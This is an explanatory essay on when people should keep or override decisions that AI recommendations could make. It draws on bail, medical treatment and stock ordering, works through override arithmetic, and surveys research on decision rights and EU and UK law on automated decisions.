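# Keeping meaningful human decision rights when AI recommendations are usually more accurate

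## What a decision right is and what an override costs

In many institutions, a person makes the decision after seeing a computer model's recommendation. A bail judge sees a risk rating before ruling on release, a loan officer sees a proposed refusal, and a store buyer sees a suggested order. The person may reject the recommendation, which can correct an error or create one. If the model alone would be right more often than the person alone, what is the power to reject for, and how often must rejections be right to improve decisions?

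*Who decides?* (McKay 2025) describes a man arrested in Fayette County, Kentucky, in August 2018 on drug, gun and traffic charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, which the man could not pay, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial. Kentucky has scored defendants' risk since 1976. The version in force from March 2011 was a checklist of twelve questions worth up to 24 points, seven of them for a new charge while another case is pending. Judges saw only whether the total counted as low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011 the state legislature added a recommendation against money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, but it made no recommendation for high-risk ones. Bail of $7,500 therefore overrides a recommendation only if the defendant is rated low or moderate risk.

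A checklist is much simpler than a modern AI system, but the judge faces much the same problem with either. A released defendant may commit a crime or miss the court date, while a jailed one may lose a job and is more likely to plead guilty. The judge learns only about mistaken releases, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it makes it hard to tell whether an override was right.

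### Rights, recommendations and real control

A decision right is the recognised power to settle a matter, whether or not the holder follows advice. A recommendation is an AI output that favours one option and leaves the decision to a person. "Moderate risk" is a prediction, while "set no money bail" is a recommendation, because someone has already worked out what should follow from the risk. Kentucky's 2011 law added recommendations to risk ratings that judges already had, and Albright found in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that lenient recommendations raised lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases.

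An override is a human decision that departs from the recommendation. Deference means adopting a recommendation because of its source, without independently judging that it is right. A judge who reads the file and reaches the same conclusion as the recommendation on their own has not deferred, although the court record would look the same if they had.

"The human decides" can describe several different rights, and an institution can hand them to different people.

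| Right | What the holder can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| To decide each case | Rule on every case; nothing takes effect before that | A judge setting bail |
| To override | Stop or replace an output that would otherwise take effect | A buyer changing an automatic store order before it goes out |
| To set the goal or threshold | Choose what the system predicts, and the score at which its advice changes | The Kentucky legislature tying "no money bail" to low and moderate ratings |
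| To contest a result | Make someone look again at a decision | A defendant asking a court to review bail |

A hospital could let software decide every routine case while its doctors set the decision threshold. Those doctors may have at least as much say as doctors who sign every decision but use a threshold chosen by a vendor. The person affected by a decision holds the right to contest it, and some laws guarantee that right in the form of human review.

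A person can hold any of these rights on paper without controlling what happens. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders have formal authority over a board that they barely control, and top executives often rubber-stamp the projects that their divisions propose.

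In their model a principal holds the formal right, and an agent investigates possible projects and recommends one. The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and a higher E costs her more effort. The agent learns it with probability e. Write B for what the principal gains from her best project, and α (between 0 and 1) for how much of that gain she can expect from the agent's favourite. Her expected payoff is

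EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

where g(E) is the cost of her effort. The first term covers the occasions when she knows enough to choose for herself. The second covers those when she does not know but the agent does, and she approves whatever he proposes. Approving is the sensible thing to do, since a blind choice of her own could easily turn out worse. On those occasions the agent has real authority and she has only the formal kind.

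If the agent is an AI, the marginal value of E to the principal is B(1 − eα), before accounting for her effort. If approving the AI's proposals already gets her 90% of what she could achieve when fully informed, looking into a case herself is worth the remaining 10%. At 99%, it is worth 1%. So a busy, rational person will look into fewer cases as the AI improves, and real authority will shift to the AI while everyone's formal rights stay the same. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgent deadlines among the things that increase a subordinate's real authority, and a crowded bail docket has both.

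The analogy is imperfect because the paper's agent is a person with a career to look after, and much of the paper concerns how to keep him motivated, which has no clear counterpart in software. But α still has a meaning for software, since a model that predicts missed court dates is useful to a judge only to the extent that missed court dates are what the judge should care about.

### Experts against formulas

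Researchers were comparing expert judgement with formulas long before modern AI. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 Illinois parolees. He counted how many of 21 factors were in each man's favour and compared the tally with the forecasts of three prison psychiatrists. Grove and Meehl (1996) report in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that the psychiatrists were slightly better than the tally at predicting success on parole and markedly worse at predicting failure. The psychiatrists also left a sizable fraction of the cases undecided, while the tally covered every case.

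Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, gathered about 20 such comparisons in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. In clinical prediction, a person weighs the evidence in their head, while in statistical prediction a fixed rule combines it. By Grove and Meehl's later count, the rule was at least as accurate as the person in every study. One of the studies, from 1943, compared college counsellors with an equation that used only an aptitude test score and the high school record. The counsellors also had personality and interest inventories, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. They were about as accurate as the equation in predicting women's grades and less accurate in predicting men's.

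The pattern held in later studies. Grove and Meehl reported on 136 of them, covering medical diagnosis, job success and parole violation, among other subjects. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64, the two methods were about equal in another 64, and the human judges were more accurate in 8. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) gives the full analysis and puts the formulas' average advantage at about 10%. The advantage is consistent but not overwhelming, given how many of the studies were ties. In most of the studies, though, the humans had all the formula's information and more, so a tie reflects less well on them than it would if both had the same information.

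Meehl himself made the best-known argument for letting people override a formula. Suppose an equation gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the movies on Friday night, but you then learn that he broke his leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. You should ignore the equation. The cast is private information, a fact about the case that the person has and the AI lacks. Each such fact is too rare for a formula's designer to have included, but there are many different ones, and together they could affect a sizable group of cases.

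Grove and Meehl accepted the example but denied that it justified many overrides. Anyone can see a hip cast, and everyone agrees on how it affects a person's plans for the evening. A parole board that feels a prisoner has reformed may be wrong both about the change and about what it predicts. Grove and Meehl also argued from overall accuracy. Experts and formulas score the same on cases where they agree, so if experts were right more often than not where they disagree, they would be more accurate overall. They are not, so their departures from the formula must be wrong at least as often as they are right.

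Grove and Meehl themselves pointed out a gap in this. Most disagreements probably have nothing to do with broken legs. They arise because the expert gives the same facts different weights than the formula does, or weighs them inconsistently from one day to the next. Those disagreements could be bad enough to hide a smaller set of excellent ones in the overall results. Grove and Meehl advised experts to keep overriding in clear-cut cases but to set a high threshold, and added that they knew of no study that tested the point. Most of the studies also compared an expert alone with a formula alone, rather than observing an expert who could see the formula's answer. Later work does observe such experts. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found that 90% of the bail judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

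### The arithmetic of an override

Take a decision with two options, so that whenever the AI is wrong the other option is right. Let r be the share of all cases that the person overrides. Let q be the override precision, the share of overrides in which the person was right and the AI wrong. The overrides then correct rq of all cases and spoil r(1 − q) of them, and accuracy changes by

rq − r(1 − q) = r(2q − 1)

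If both kinds of error cost the same, overriding helps only when q is above one half.

Suppose the AI is right in 90 of 100 cases. A person overrides it in 10 of the 100, and the AI was wrong in 3 of those 10. She corrects 3 errors and introduces 7, so accuracy falls from 90% to 86%. The formula gives the same 4-point drop, 0.10 × (0.6 − 1) = −0.04.

This person is better than chance at spotting the AI's mistakes. Ten overrides chosen at random would have caught one AI error on average, and hers caught three. Her overrides still make the results worse, which is easy to overlook when the three rescues are what everyone remembers.

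The same example illustrates what Grove and Meehl meant by drowning. Suppose 2 of her 10 overrides rested on broken-leg facts and both were right. In the other 8, she weighed familiar facts differently from the AI and was right once. Accuracy would have been 92% if she had made only the first two overrides, compared with 90% under a ban and 86% with all 10. An average precision of 30% is therefore a sign of a problem, but not enough reason for an institution to abolish the override.

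With three or more options, the calculation changes slightly because the person and the AI can both be wrong, and overrides in those cases don't affect accuracy. Overriding then improves accuracy if the person was right in more of the overridden cases than the AI was, which can happen even when the person was right in fewer than half of them.

### Why a better AI is harder to correct

If an AI is right in 99 of 100 cases, someone who overrides 10 of them can be right in at most one of those overrides, a precision of 10%. Even if they catch the one error, the other nine overrides replace right answers with wrong ones, and accuracy falls to 91%. In general, overrides cannot correct more cases than the AI gets wrong, so anyone who overrides more than a fraction 2(1 − a) of the cases, where a is the AI's accuracy, is certain to lower accuracy, however skilled they are.

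For a single case, the strength of the evidence against the recommendation is what matters. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Doctors use it to interpret test results. *Diagnostic tests performance indices* (Habibzadeh, 2025) gives the example of a blood test for prostate cancer that is positive in 72% of men with the disease and 7% of men without it. A positive result therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 10.3 (72% divided by 7%).

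The ratio acts on odds, which are the probability that something is so divided by the probability that it is not. The rule is

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

In Habibzadeh's example, an 80-year-old man has an 80% chance of cancer before the test, or odds of 4 to 1. A positive result raises the odds to about 41 to 1, a probability of 98%. For a 25-year-old man whose chance was 0.5% before the test, the same result leaves the probability below 5%. The test is equally good for both men, but the younger man was very unlikely to have cancer before he took it.

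A person facing an accurate AI is in the position of the doctor with the younger man. Before she looks at anything else, the odds that the recommendation is wrong are (1 − a)/a, which at 90% accuracy is 1 to 9. She should override only if her evidence brings those odds above 1, so the evidence needs a likelihood ratio greater than

a/(1 − a)

An objection makes it more likely than not that the AI is wrong only if its likelihood ratio exceeds the odds that the AI is right, which are 9 to 1 at 90% accuracy and 99 to 1 at 99%. The person in the worked example overrode 3 of the AI's 10 errors (30%) and 7 of its 90 correct answers (7.8%). Her objections therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 3.9, which is respectable for a hunch but less than half of the 9 she needed.

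The table gives the bar at several levels of accuracy. Its last column shows the probability that the AI is wrong, given evidence as strong as the prostate test.

| AI accuracy | Likelihood ratio needed | Override rate above which accuracy must fall | Chance the AI is wrong, given evidence with a ratio of 10.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 40% | 72% |
| 90% | 9 | 20% | 53% |
| 95% | 19 | 10% | 35% |
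| 99% | 99 | 2% | 9% |

The hip cast meets any of these thresholds, because almost nobody in a fresh hip cast goes to the movies. Little else that a professional notices in a working day is nearly as predictive.

The evidence for an override has to be new to the AI. A Kentucky judge who sets bail because the file shows a pending case is counting that case twice, since the checklist has already given it seven points. The relevant likelihood ratio is the one calculated given the AI's inputs, and it is 1 for a fact the AI has already weighed properly. People's private information can also shrink as the AI gets more inputs. If a later version of the movie equation used hospital records, knowing about the leg cast would no longer give anyone an advantage.

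The other qualification, which works in the person's favour, is that the a in the formula should be the AI's accuracy on cases like the one at hand, not its overall average. An AI that is right 90% of the time overall may be right only 60% of the time for a recognisable group, such as defendants who have just moved from another state and have thin records. For them the bar is 1.5, so fairly ordinary evidence is enough to justify an override.

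### When one error costs more than the other

So far both errors have cost the same, and in bail or medicine they seldom do. Let k be the cost of a wrong override divided by the cost of wrongly following the recommendation. Overriding then pays when

q > k/(1 + k), or for a single case, when the likelihood ratio exceeds k × a/(1 − a)

When k = 1, these rules are the same as the earlier ones. If the AI recommends release, and freeing someone who goes on to commit a crime is four times as bad as jailing someone who would have behaved, then k is one quarter. The precision needed falls to 20%, and the likelihood ratio needed at 90% accuracy falls from 9 to 2.25. The person who was right in 3 of her 10 overrides now reduces total harm by 5 units, because she prevents three errors of 4 units each and causes seven of 1 unit each, even though her accuracy is still 86%. If jailing someone who would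 have behaved were instead the error that is four times as bad, k would be 4, and she would need to be right in 80% of her overrides, with evidence at a likelihood ratio of 36.

An AI's recommendation usually already reflects that some errors do more harm than others. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer worked out how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat it. If the benefit of treating a sick patient is four times the harm of treating a healthy one, the doctor should treat when the probability of disease is 20% or higher. An AI using that threshold will correctly recommend treatment for a patient with a 30% chance of disease, even though the patient is probably healthy. A doctor who overrides all such recommendations for that reason will be right about the disease 70% of the time, but would have to be right at least 80% of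 the time to avoid doing net harm. Pauker and Kassirer also derived a threshold for when to order another test before deciding, and a person who doubts a recommendation can often do that too.

Setting k requires judging how bad each error is, which data about defendants or patients cannot settle alone. That judgement belongs to whoever holds the right to set the goal or threshold, but the person deciding the case may use a different k. A judge can expect blame for releasing someone who then commits a crime but hardly any for a needless detention, and McKay notes that this may make decisions harsher. Similarly, in Albright's reading of the Kentucky results, judges released more people after the legislature recommended leniency because the legislature then shared the blame if a release went wrong. Some judges therefore override a recommendation because they disagree with the legislature about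 how much risk to take, even though they fully accept the risk rating.

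## Choosing which decisions people should keep

If the AI is more accurate than the person, the simplest policy is to let it decide. The argument for that policy needs four premises:

1. The decision is only a prediction.
2. Whoever measured the AI's accuracy measured it against the right goal.
3. An error costs the same whoever makes it.
4. Deciding has no value apart from its result.

Anyone who accepts all four premises should hand the decision to the AI, so those who want a person to keep it should be able to say which premise fails. The answer is different for setting bail, choosing a medical treatment and ordering stock for a shop.

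### Prediction and the choice of values

Stock ordering comes close to being pure prediction. Suppose a shop makes $3 on every loaf it sells and loses $1 on every loaf it throws away. Its expected profit is highest if it orders enough loaves to cover demand with probability

cost of a missed sale / (cost of a missed sale + cost of a wasted loaf) = 3/(3 + 1) = 75%

Once the shop has set the two costs, only the forecast of demand remains, and the better forecaster should make it. Setting the costs takes some judgement. A manager who thinks empty shelves drive customers away might count a missed sale as $9, which raises the target to 90%. But the manager can make that choice once for the whole shop, without looking at each order.

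The best medical treatment can depend on what the patient values. Suppose an operation for throat cancer gives a patient a 60% chance of surviving five years but takes away their natural voice, while radiotherapy preserves the voice and gives a 40% chance. Let s be the value the patient places on surviving without their natural voice, on a scale where death is 0 and surviving with that voice is 1. The operation is better for this patient if 0.6s > 0.4, that is, if s is above two thirds. Even an AI with perfect survival forecasts can't tell which treatment is better without knowing s, which may differ widely between patients with identical scans.

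An AI could try to predict s as well. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) explores an AI agent that acts as a patient's proxy in advance care planning, where people record their wishes in case they later cannot speak for themselves. Human proxies are a weak benchmark because they often reinterpret or override the patient's preferences under stress. But if the patient can still answer, it is better to ask than to predict. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, adds that some choices change the person who makes them, so nobody can fully judge the outcome beforehand. A model can estimate how likely an outcome is but not what it will mean to the person living with it.

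People may be more willing to let an algorithm pursue a set goal than to let it infer what they want. The Swiss research institute TWI reports an experiment in which participants could let an algorithm choose between lotteries for them. Most were happy to delegate to an algorithm that maximised expected winnings, but noticeably fewer delegated to one that tried to choose what their past choices suggested they would want.

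A bail decision requires both a prediction and a value judgment about how much risk justifies jailing someone who has not been convicted. Kentucky's legislature made part of that judgment when it tied its recommendation to the risk ratings. The need for a value judgment is a good reason for people to set the risk threshold, but a weaker reason for each judge to set it again in every case.

### Accuracy at the wrong task

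An AI can accurately predict something only loosely related to what the institution cares about. A model trained on past sales has no record of the customers who found the shelf empty, so it may predict sales very well and still order too little. A model that predicts missed court dates may treat a defendant who overslept like one who fled the state. Ji notes that such systems turn need into a predicted cost and merit into a score.

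Economists have studied the same problem between people. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) summarises the economist Wouter Dessein's result that delegating to someone better informed is efficient only if their preferences are close enough to one's own. Suppose an AI finds the option that best fits its objective 99% of the time, but that option delivers only 70% of what the institution could gain. In Aghion and Tirole's notation, the AI is worth 0.99 × 0.70, or about 69% of the possible gain. A person with the right goal who finds the best option 75% of the time would do better, despite finding the option that fits their goal much less often than the AI finds the one that fits its objective.

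This doesn't mean the person should review every case. The shop can estimate its lost sales and retrain the model, which corrects all future orders at once, while overrides help only when a buyer notices the problem. Case-by-case control makes more sense when nobody can write down the goal in advance. Theories of incomplete contracts, which *Behavioural feasible set* also discusses, start from the fact that no agreement can cover every situation, so somebody must have the right to decide whatever it leaves out.

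### Whether it matters who made the error

An error can have larger consequences when it comes from a system that makes many decisions at once, because the same error can affect all of them. Suppose 400 shop buyers misjudge weekly demand, each with a typical error (a standard deviation) of 100 units, and their errors are independent. Overestimates and underestimates partly cancel, so the chain's total error is typically 100 × √400 = 2,000 units. If one AI instead orders for all 400 shops, with a typical error of 50 units that is the same in every shop, the total error is typically 50 × 400 = 20,000 units. The chain's warehouse then faces swings ten times as large, even though the AI is twice as accurate in each shop.

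This is an extreme case, since real buyers share some mistakes and a real AI's mistakes vary from shop to shop. A shared fault is also easier to find and needs only one repair. The sensible response is to have somebody watch the totals, which doesn't require letting 400 people override the AI.

Another difference is that a person can answer for an error. A defendant, for example, can ask the judge for reasons and challenge them on appeal. But having somebody to blame is a poor reason to keep a decision with a person. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. An institution can also answer for its software by explaining the error and compensating whoever it hurt.

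### Authority as a service

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that authority is normally justified when following its directives helps people act on the reasons that already apply to them better than trying to work things out themselves would. In his example, two people in a dispute ask an arbitrator to weigh both sides, then act on the ruling instead of weighing the same considerations again.

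By this standard, a buyer has good reason to defer to an AI that orders stock better than they do, because following it is the better way to keep shelves full and waste low. The buyer should also stop adjusting the AI's orders for last month's sales, because the AI has already taken them into account.

Raz left room for rejecting clear mistakes, which he distinguished from large ones. If someone adds thirty numbers, only one of which has a decimal fraction, and gets a whole number, the total is clearly wrong even if the error is tiny. But an error of several thousand might go unnoticed until someone redid the whole sum. The mistake revealed by Meehl's hip cast is clear in this sense.

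The main objection to applying this account to AI is that an AI has no view about what anyone should do. Raz thought that an authority's directives should rest on the reasons its subjects have, and that a directive must at least be presented as somebody's view of how they should act. A model trained on missed court dates leaves out how jail would harm the defendant. One reply is that Raz's test is whether people do better by following the directive, whatever produced it. That reply is weak for a bare prediction, which is only evidence to weigh. It is stronger for a recommendation like Kentucky's, which expresses the legislature's view of how judges should act. Any authority the recommendation has over a judge is also the legislature's.

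Whether people have a reason to follow an AI also depends on whose reasons it serves. If it helps judges do their job better, they have a reason to follow it, but a defendant may have different reasons and no cause to accept the result. Raz's 2006 essay *The Problem of Authority* further limits his account to cases where deciding correctly matters more than deciding for oneself. Someone might reasonably choose their own career even if an adviser would choose a better one.

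### What people will pay to decide

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) measured whether people value deciding for its own sake by comparing decisions with otherwise identical lotteries. A participant acting as principal had the right to choose a project and an effort level. More effort cost more but made success more likely. The principal could give this right to a partner, and stated the minimum effort they would require from the partner to do so. At that minimum, the principal should find keeping the right and giving it up equally attractive.

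Keeping the decision and delegating it each amount to a lottery with known odds and payoffs. The experimenters later offered participants the same lotteries with no decision attached and measured the sure sum each was worth to them. If the decision right had no value of its own, the two lotteries would be worth the same. Participants valued the delegation lottery about 17% more on average, which means they had demanded that much extra to give up the right.

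In *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014), participants looked at logic questions for 15 seconds each and estimated the chance that they, or an anonymous partner, would answer correctly. They then repeatedly chose between a bet that paid $20 if they got one of their own questions right and a bet that paid $20 if the partner got a different question right. Someone who estimated 60% for themselves and 70% for the partner, but still bet on themselves, gave up 10% of $20, or $2, in expected winnings by their own estimates.

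To earn the most money by their own estimates, participants should have bet on themselves in 56.4% of the choices, but they did so in 64.9%. The average participant gave up 8–15% of expected earnings from the bets to keep control. This premium varied widely. In a 2012 version of the paper, Owens and colleagues reported that the most common premium was zero, that more than a quarter of participants had a positive one, and that some preferred not to have control. A separate group, who saw the questions but never estimated any probabilities, bet on themselves more often. The premium may therefore be larger in ordinary life, where people don't see the odds next to the choice.

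In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) let participants delegate hiring and forecasting decisions to an AI and, separately, to a person. Participants delegated too little to both, even after learning that both performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI. Some apparent distrust of algorithms may therefore be reluctance to give up decisions to anyone.

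Being able to override an algorithm can ease that reluctance. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025), between 45% and 86% of participants let an algorithm set prices, and significantly more did so when they could override its prices. Similarly, in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of work and everyday tasks, participants often wanted AI to do much of a task while they stayed involved or kept the final decision.

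However, some people would prefer not to make hard decisions themselves. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) reports two experiments with 5,639 people in total. Participants could direct a real donation to either a mosquito net for one child or vitamin A supplements for seven, and the experimenters paid out one donation in ten. Before choosing, participants could delegate the choice to an AI or to another participant, depending on their group. In the first experiment, 17% of those offered the AI delegated, compared with 6.75% of those offered another participant. In the second, which had larger and more representative samples, the figures were 27.8% and 18.3%.

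Most people kept the decision in both experiments, but the reasons others delegated it are worrying for anyone designing human oversight. In the second experiment, delegation to the AI rose from 25.9% when the choice was hypothetical to 29.7% when it was real, while delegation to a person fell. Participants offered an AI delegate also rated AI's moral ability higher when the choice was real, although they had no more information about it. Hüholt and Szech think people talked themselves into trusting the AI so they could pass on the responsibility. Delegation was most common among those who found the choice very difficult, so a judge or doctor may be most tempted to give up a decision right in the hardest cases.

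The premium supports some decision rights much better than others. Participants in the quiz paid for control with their own money. Owens and colleagues point out that losing money through overconfidence plainly makes people worse off, while it is less clear that paying for control does. Similarly, a patient who accepts a slightly worse prognosis in order to choose for herself bears the loss herself. A judge who enjoys deciding bail is in a different position, because the judge's errors harm defendants and crime victims.

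### What the law requires

European and British law protects people affected by automated decisions, whether or not a human would decide better. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The automatic refusal of an online credit application is one example. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A separate directive sets a similar rule for police and criminal justice.

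In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for organisations to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee approve each output. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which argued that it only supplied scores and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court was looking at real authority, in Aghion and Tirole's sense, but it did not say exactly how strongly the lender must rely on the score.

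Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. This includes enabling overseers to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias (following a machine's advice when available evidence shows it to be wrong), and disregard, override or reverse an output. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

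These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a regulation postponing them took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The industry federation Leaseurope gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) places AI for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement in the earlier group. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) calls the amendments more cosmetic than real and says the EU has only given itself more time.

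The GDPR starts from a right not to face significant decisions that are solely automated, but the UK has moved towards allowing most of them and relying on people's right to contest them. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations can generally make such decisions if they tell the people affected, let them make representations, and allow them to obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. A decision counts as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

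An automatic bread order falls outside all of these rules, since it decides nothing about a person.

### Doubts about a right to a human decision

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, concludes that none of four possible grounds justifies a general right against the state to a human decision. The grounds are accuracy across the population, people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the need for properly reasoned and individual decisions, and harm to third parties. Huq instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", meaning one that is statistically sound and respects due process, privacy and equality.

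In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that people who judge others in a democracy should themselves be open to being judged. An AI could not one day be a defendant, as a human judge could. This is a serious reason for human judgement in criminal cases, and it does not depend on accuracy. But if judges override an algorithm as badly as most of those Angelova and colleagues studied, the people affected by the errors might reasonably prefer fewer of them. The argument is also weak for a parking fine or a small loan, where few people would accept more mistakes to have a decision-maker who could be in their place.

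Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, has nearly the opposite worry, that requiring human oversight protects people too little. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies and argues that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies expect. The policies can then do harm by letting an agency adopt a flawed or contested algorithm and defend it on the grounds that a human has the final word. Green would require the agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that it is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works, and then to submit its case to public review.

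Gaube and colleagues accept that human oversight fails easily, but they think better design can help. They would have one person correct individual outputs as they appear, developers look for patterns over time and retrain the system, and compliance officers enforce the rules. A radiologist, for example, might correct one patient's report while someone else checks whether the AI is getting worse. This partly answers Green, since unfair treatment of a group rarely shows up in a single case. But Gaube and colleagues offer a framework, and they acknowledge that the conditions for effective oversight are not yet understood. Until an institution has evidence that its own reviewers catch errors, it should not count their presence as a safeguard when deciding whether to adopt the AI.

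### Sorting decisions

An institution can begin by writing down the prediction and the value judgment separately. For the throat cancer patient, the prediction is "60% survive with the operation and 40% with radiotherapy", and the value judgment is how much keeping their voice matters compared with a better chance of survival. The AI might take over the prediction, but not the value judgment. People can make that judgment once and build it into a threshold if it is the same for every case, as with the cost of an unsold loaf, but somebody has to make it case by case if it varies from person to person.

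Decision rights should also depend on who bears the consequences. Someone who bears most of them has the strongest claim to decide, and can reasonably give up some accuracy for control. That claim weakens as the consequences spread to others, which is why a defendant cannot set their own bail. Ji argues that debates about human oversight focus too much on the professional using the AI and too little on whether the person subject to the decision can understand and question it.

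The harder a decision is to reverse, the more people should check it before it takes effect. A shop can correct a bad bread order the next day, so it can let the AI place orders and review the results weekly. Nobody can give back 83 days in jail or a removed larynx, so a right to contest such a decision does little good if the review comes afterwards.

The institution can then assign each right to the party with the best claim to it. The affected person should usually decide when the choice depends on their own values and mainly affects them. A professional should have the right to override the AI when they are likely to have information it lacks, or when nobody can specify the goal in advance. Professionals sometimes also argue that they need to keep making decisions to stay skilled, and *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez) treats skilled competence as one part of autonomy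 that AI support can affect. This is a reason to keep some cases for practice, preferably ones where errors do little harm. The institution, or the legislature above it, should set goals and thresholds that need to be the same for everyone.

| | Stock ordering | Choice of treatment | Bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Demand for each product | Survival and side effects | Missed court dates and new crimes |
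| Choice of values | Cost of empty shelves against waste | Length of life against quality of life | Liberty against public safety |
| Who bears the result | Mostly the shop | Mostly the patient | The defendant and possible victims |
| Reversible? | Usually, within days | Often not | Release can be revoked; time in jail cannot be returned |
| Sets the goal or threshold | Management | The patient | The legislature |
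| Decides each case | The AI | The patient, with a doctor's advice | A judge |
| Can override or contest | A buyer with local knowledge can override | The patient can refuse or seek a second opinion | The defendant can seek prompt review |

Bail is the least certain case. A legislature that cared only about the number of errors might let an accurate AI order releases by itself and send defendants to a judge only when it recommends detention. Defendants the AI released would avoid the risk of a mistaken human override, and a judge would still decide every detention. This arrangement depends on the AI being more accurate than judges at identifying whom to release, which is difficult to establish because of the selective labels problem.

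## Testing whether the AI is more accurate

Before limiting anyone's discretion, an institution should check that its AI is more accurate by comparing three arrangements on the same kind of cases: the person alone, the AI alone, and the person with the AI's recommendation. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment that measured all three on two tasks. The AI was equally accurate on both tasks, but people's accuracy differed between them.

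| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

A travel site that measured only its reviewers, with and without the AI, would see accuracy rise by 14 points but miss that the AI alone was 4 points better still. A bird survey that compared only the person alone with the AI alone would drop the AI and lose the 9 points of accuracy that it adds to the person's work. Researchers call the bird result complementarity, meaning that a person and an AI together do better than either alone.

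### Why one score is not enough

A vendor usually offers a single score for the AI alone. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of AI in criminal courts, separates three questions: how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than judges, and what happens when judges receive its advice. A tool can predict fairly well without being better than a judge, and even a better tool can change nothing because judges ignore it.

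Raw accuracy can mislead even when the AI is assessed on its own. If fewer than 5% of defendants reoffend, a model that predicts no one will reoffend is right more than 95% of the time. Researchers therefore often report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a tool gives a higher risk score to a random person who reoffends than to a random person who doesn't. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect tool scores 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools that found values from 0.64 to 0.73. But the AUC doesn't show how many errors of each kind a tool makes, because that depends on the threshold at which its advice changes from release to bail. The AUC also doesn't show whether a tool is calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Very few studies of these tools report calibration.

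An average over all cases can also hide a group in which the person is more accurate than the AI. Suppose an AI and a person each decide 1,000 cases, of which 900 are ordinary and 100 unusual. The AI is right in 95% of the ordinary cases and 65% of the unusual ones, while the person is right in 88% of both. The AI is more accurate overall, at 92% to 88%, but it makes 35 errors in the unusual cases and the person makes 12. If unusual cases later grow from a tenth of the total to a quarter, the AI's overall accuracy falls to 87.5%, below the person's 88%, even though their accuracy on each type of case hasn't changed.

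### Selective labels

In bail cases, even a comparison on the same defendants is subject to the selective labels problem. Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants and jails the other 30.

| Judge's decision | Would miss court if released | Would appear if released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 14 | 56 | 70 |
| Jailed | ? | ? | 30 |

The judge made 14 mistaken releases. The number of mistaken detentions could be from 0 to 30, so the judge's error rate is between 14% and 44%.

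Testing an AI on the 70 released defendants doesn't solve this, because those are the people the judge thought were safe. The 30 in jail may differ from them in ways that aren't in the files, such as how they behaved in the courtroom. Banks have the same problem, because they see repayments only on the loans they granted.

### Randomising who sees the recommendation

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) worked out how much we can learn from an experiment that randomly determines, for each case, whether the judge sees the AI's recommendation. The judge still makes every decision, so a court can run the experiment even where the law forbids an AI from making the decision.

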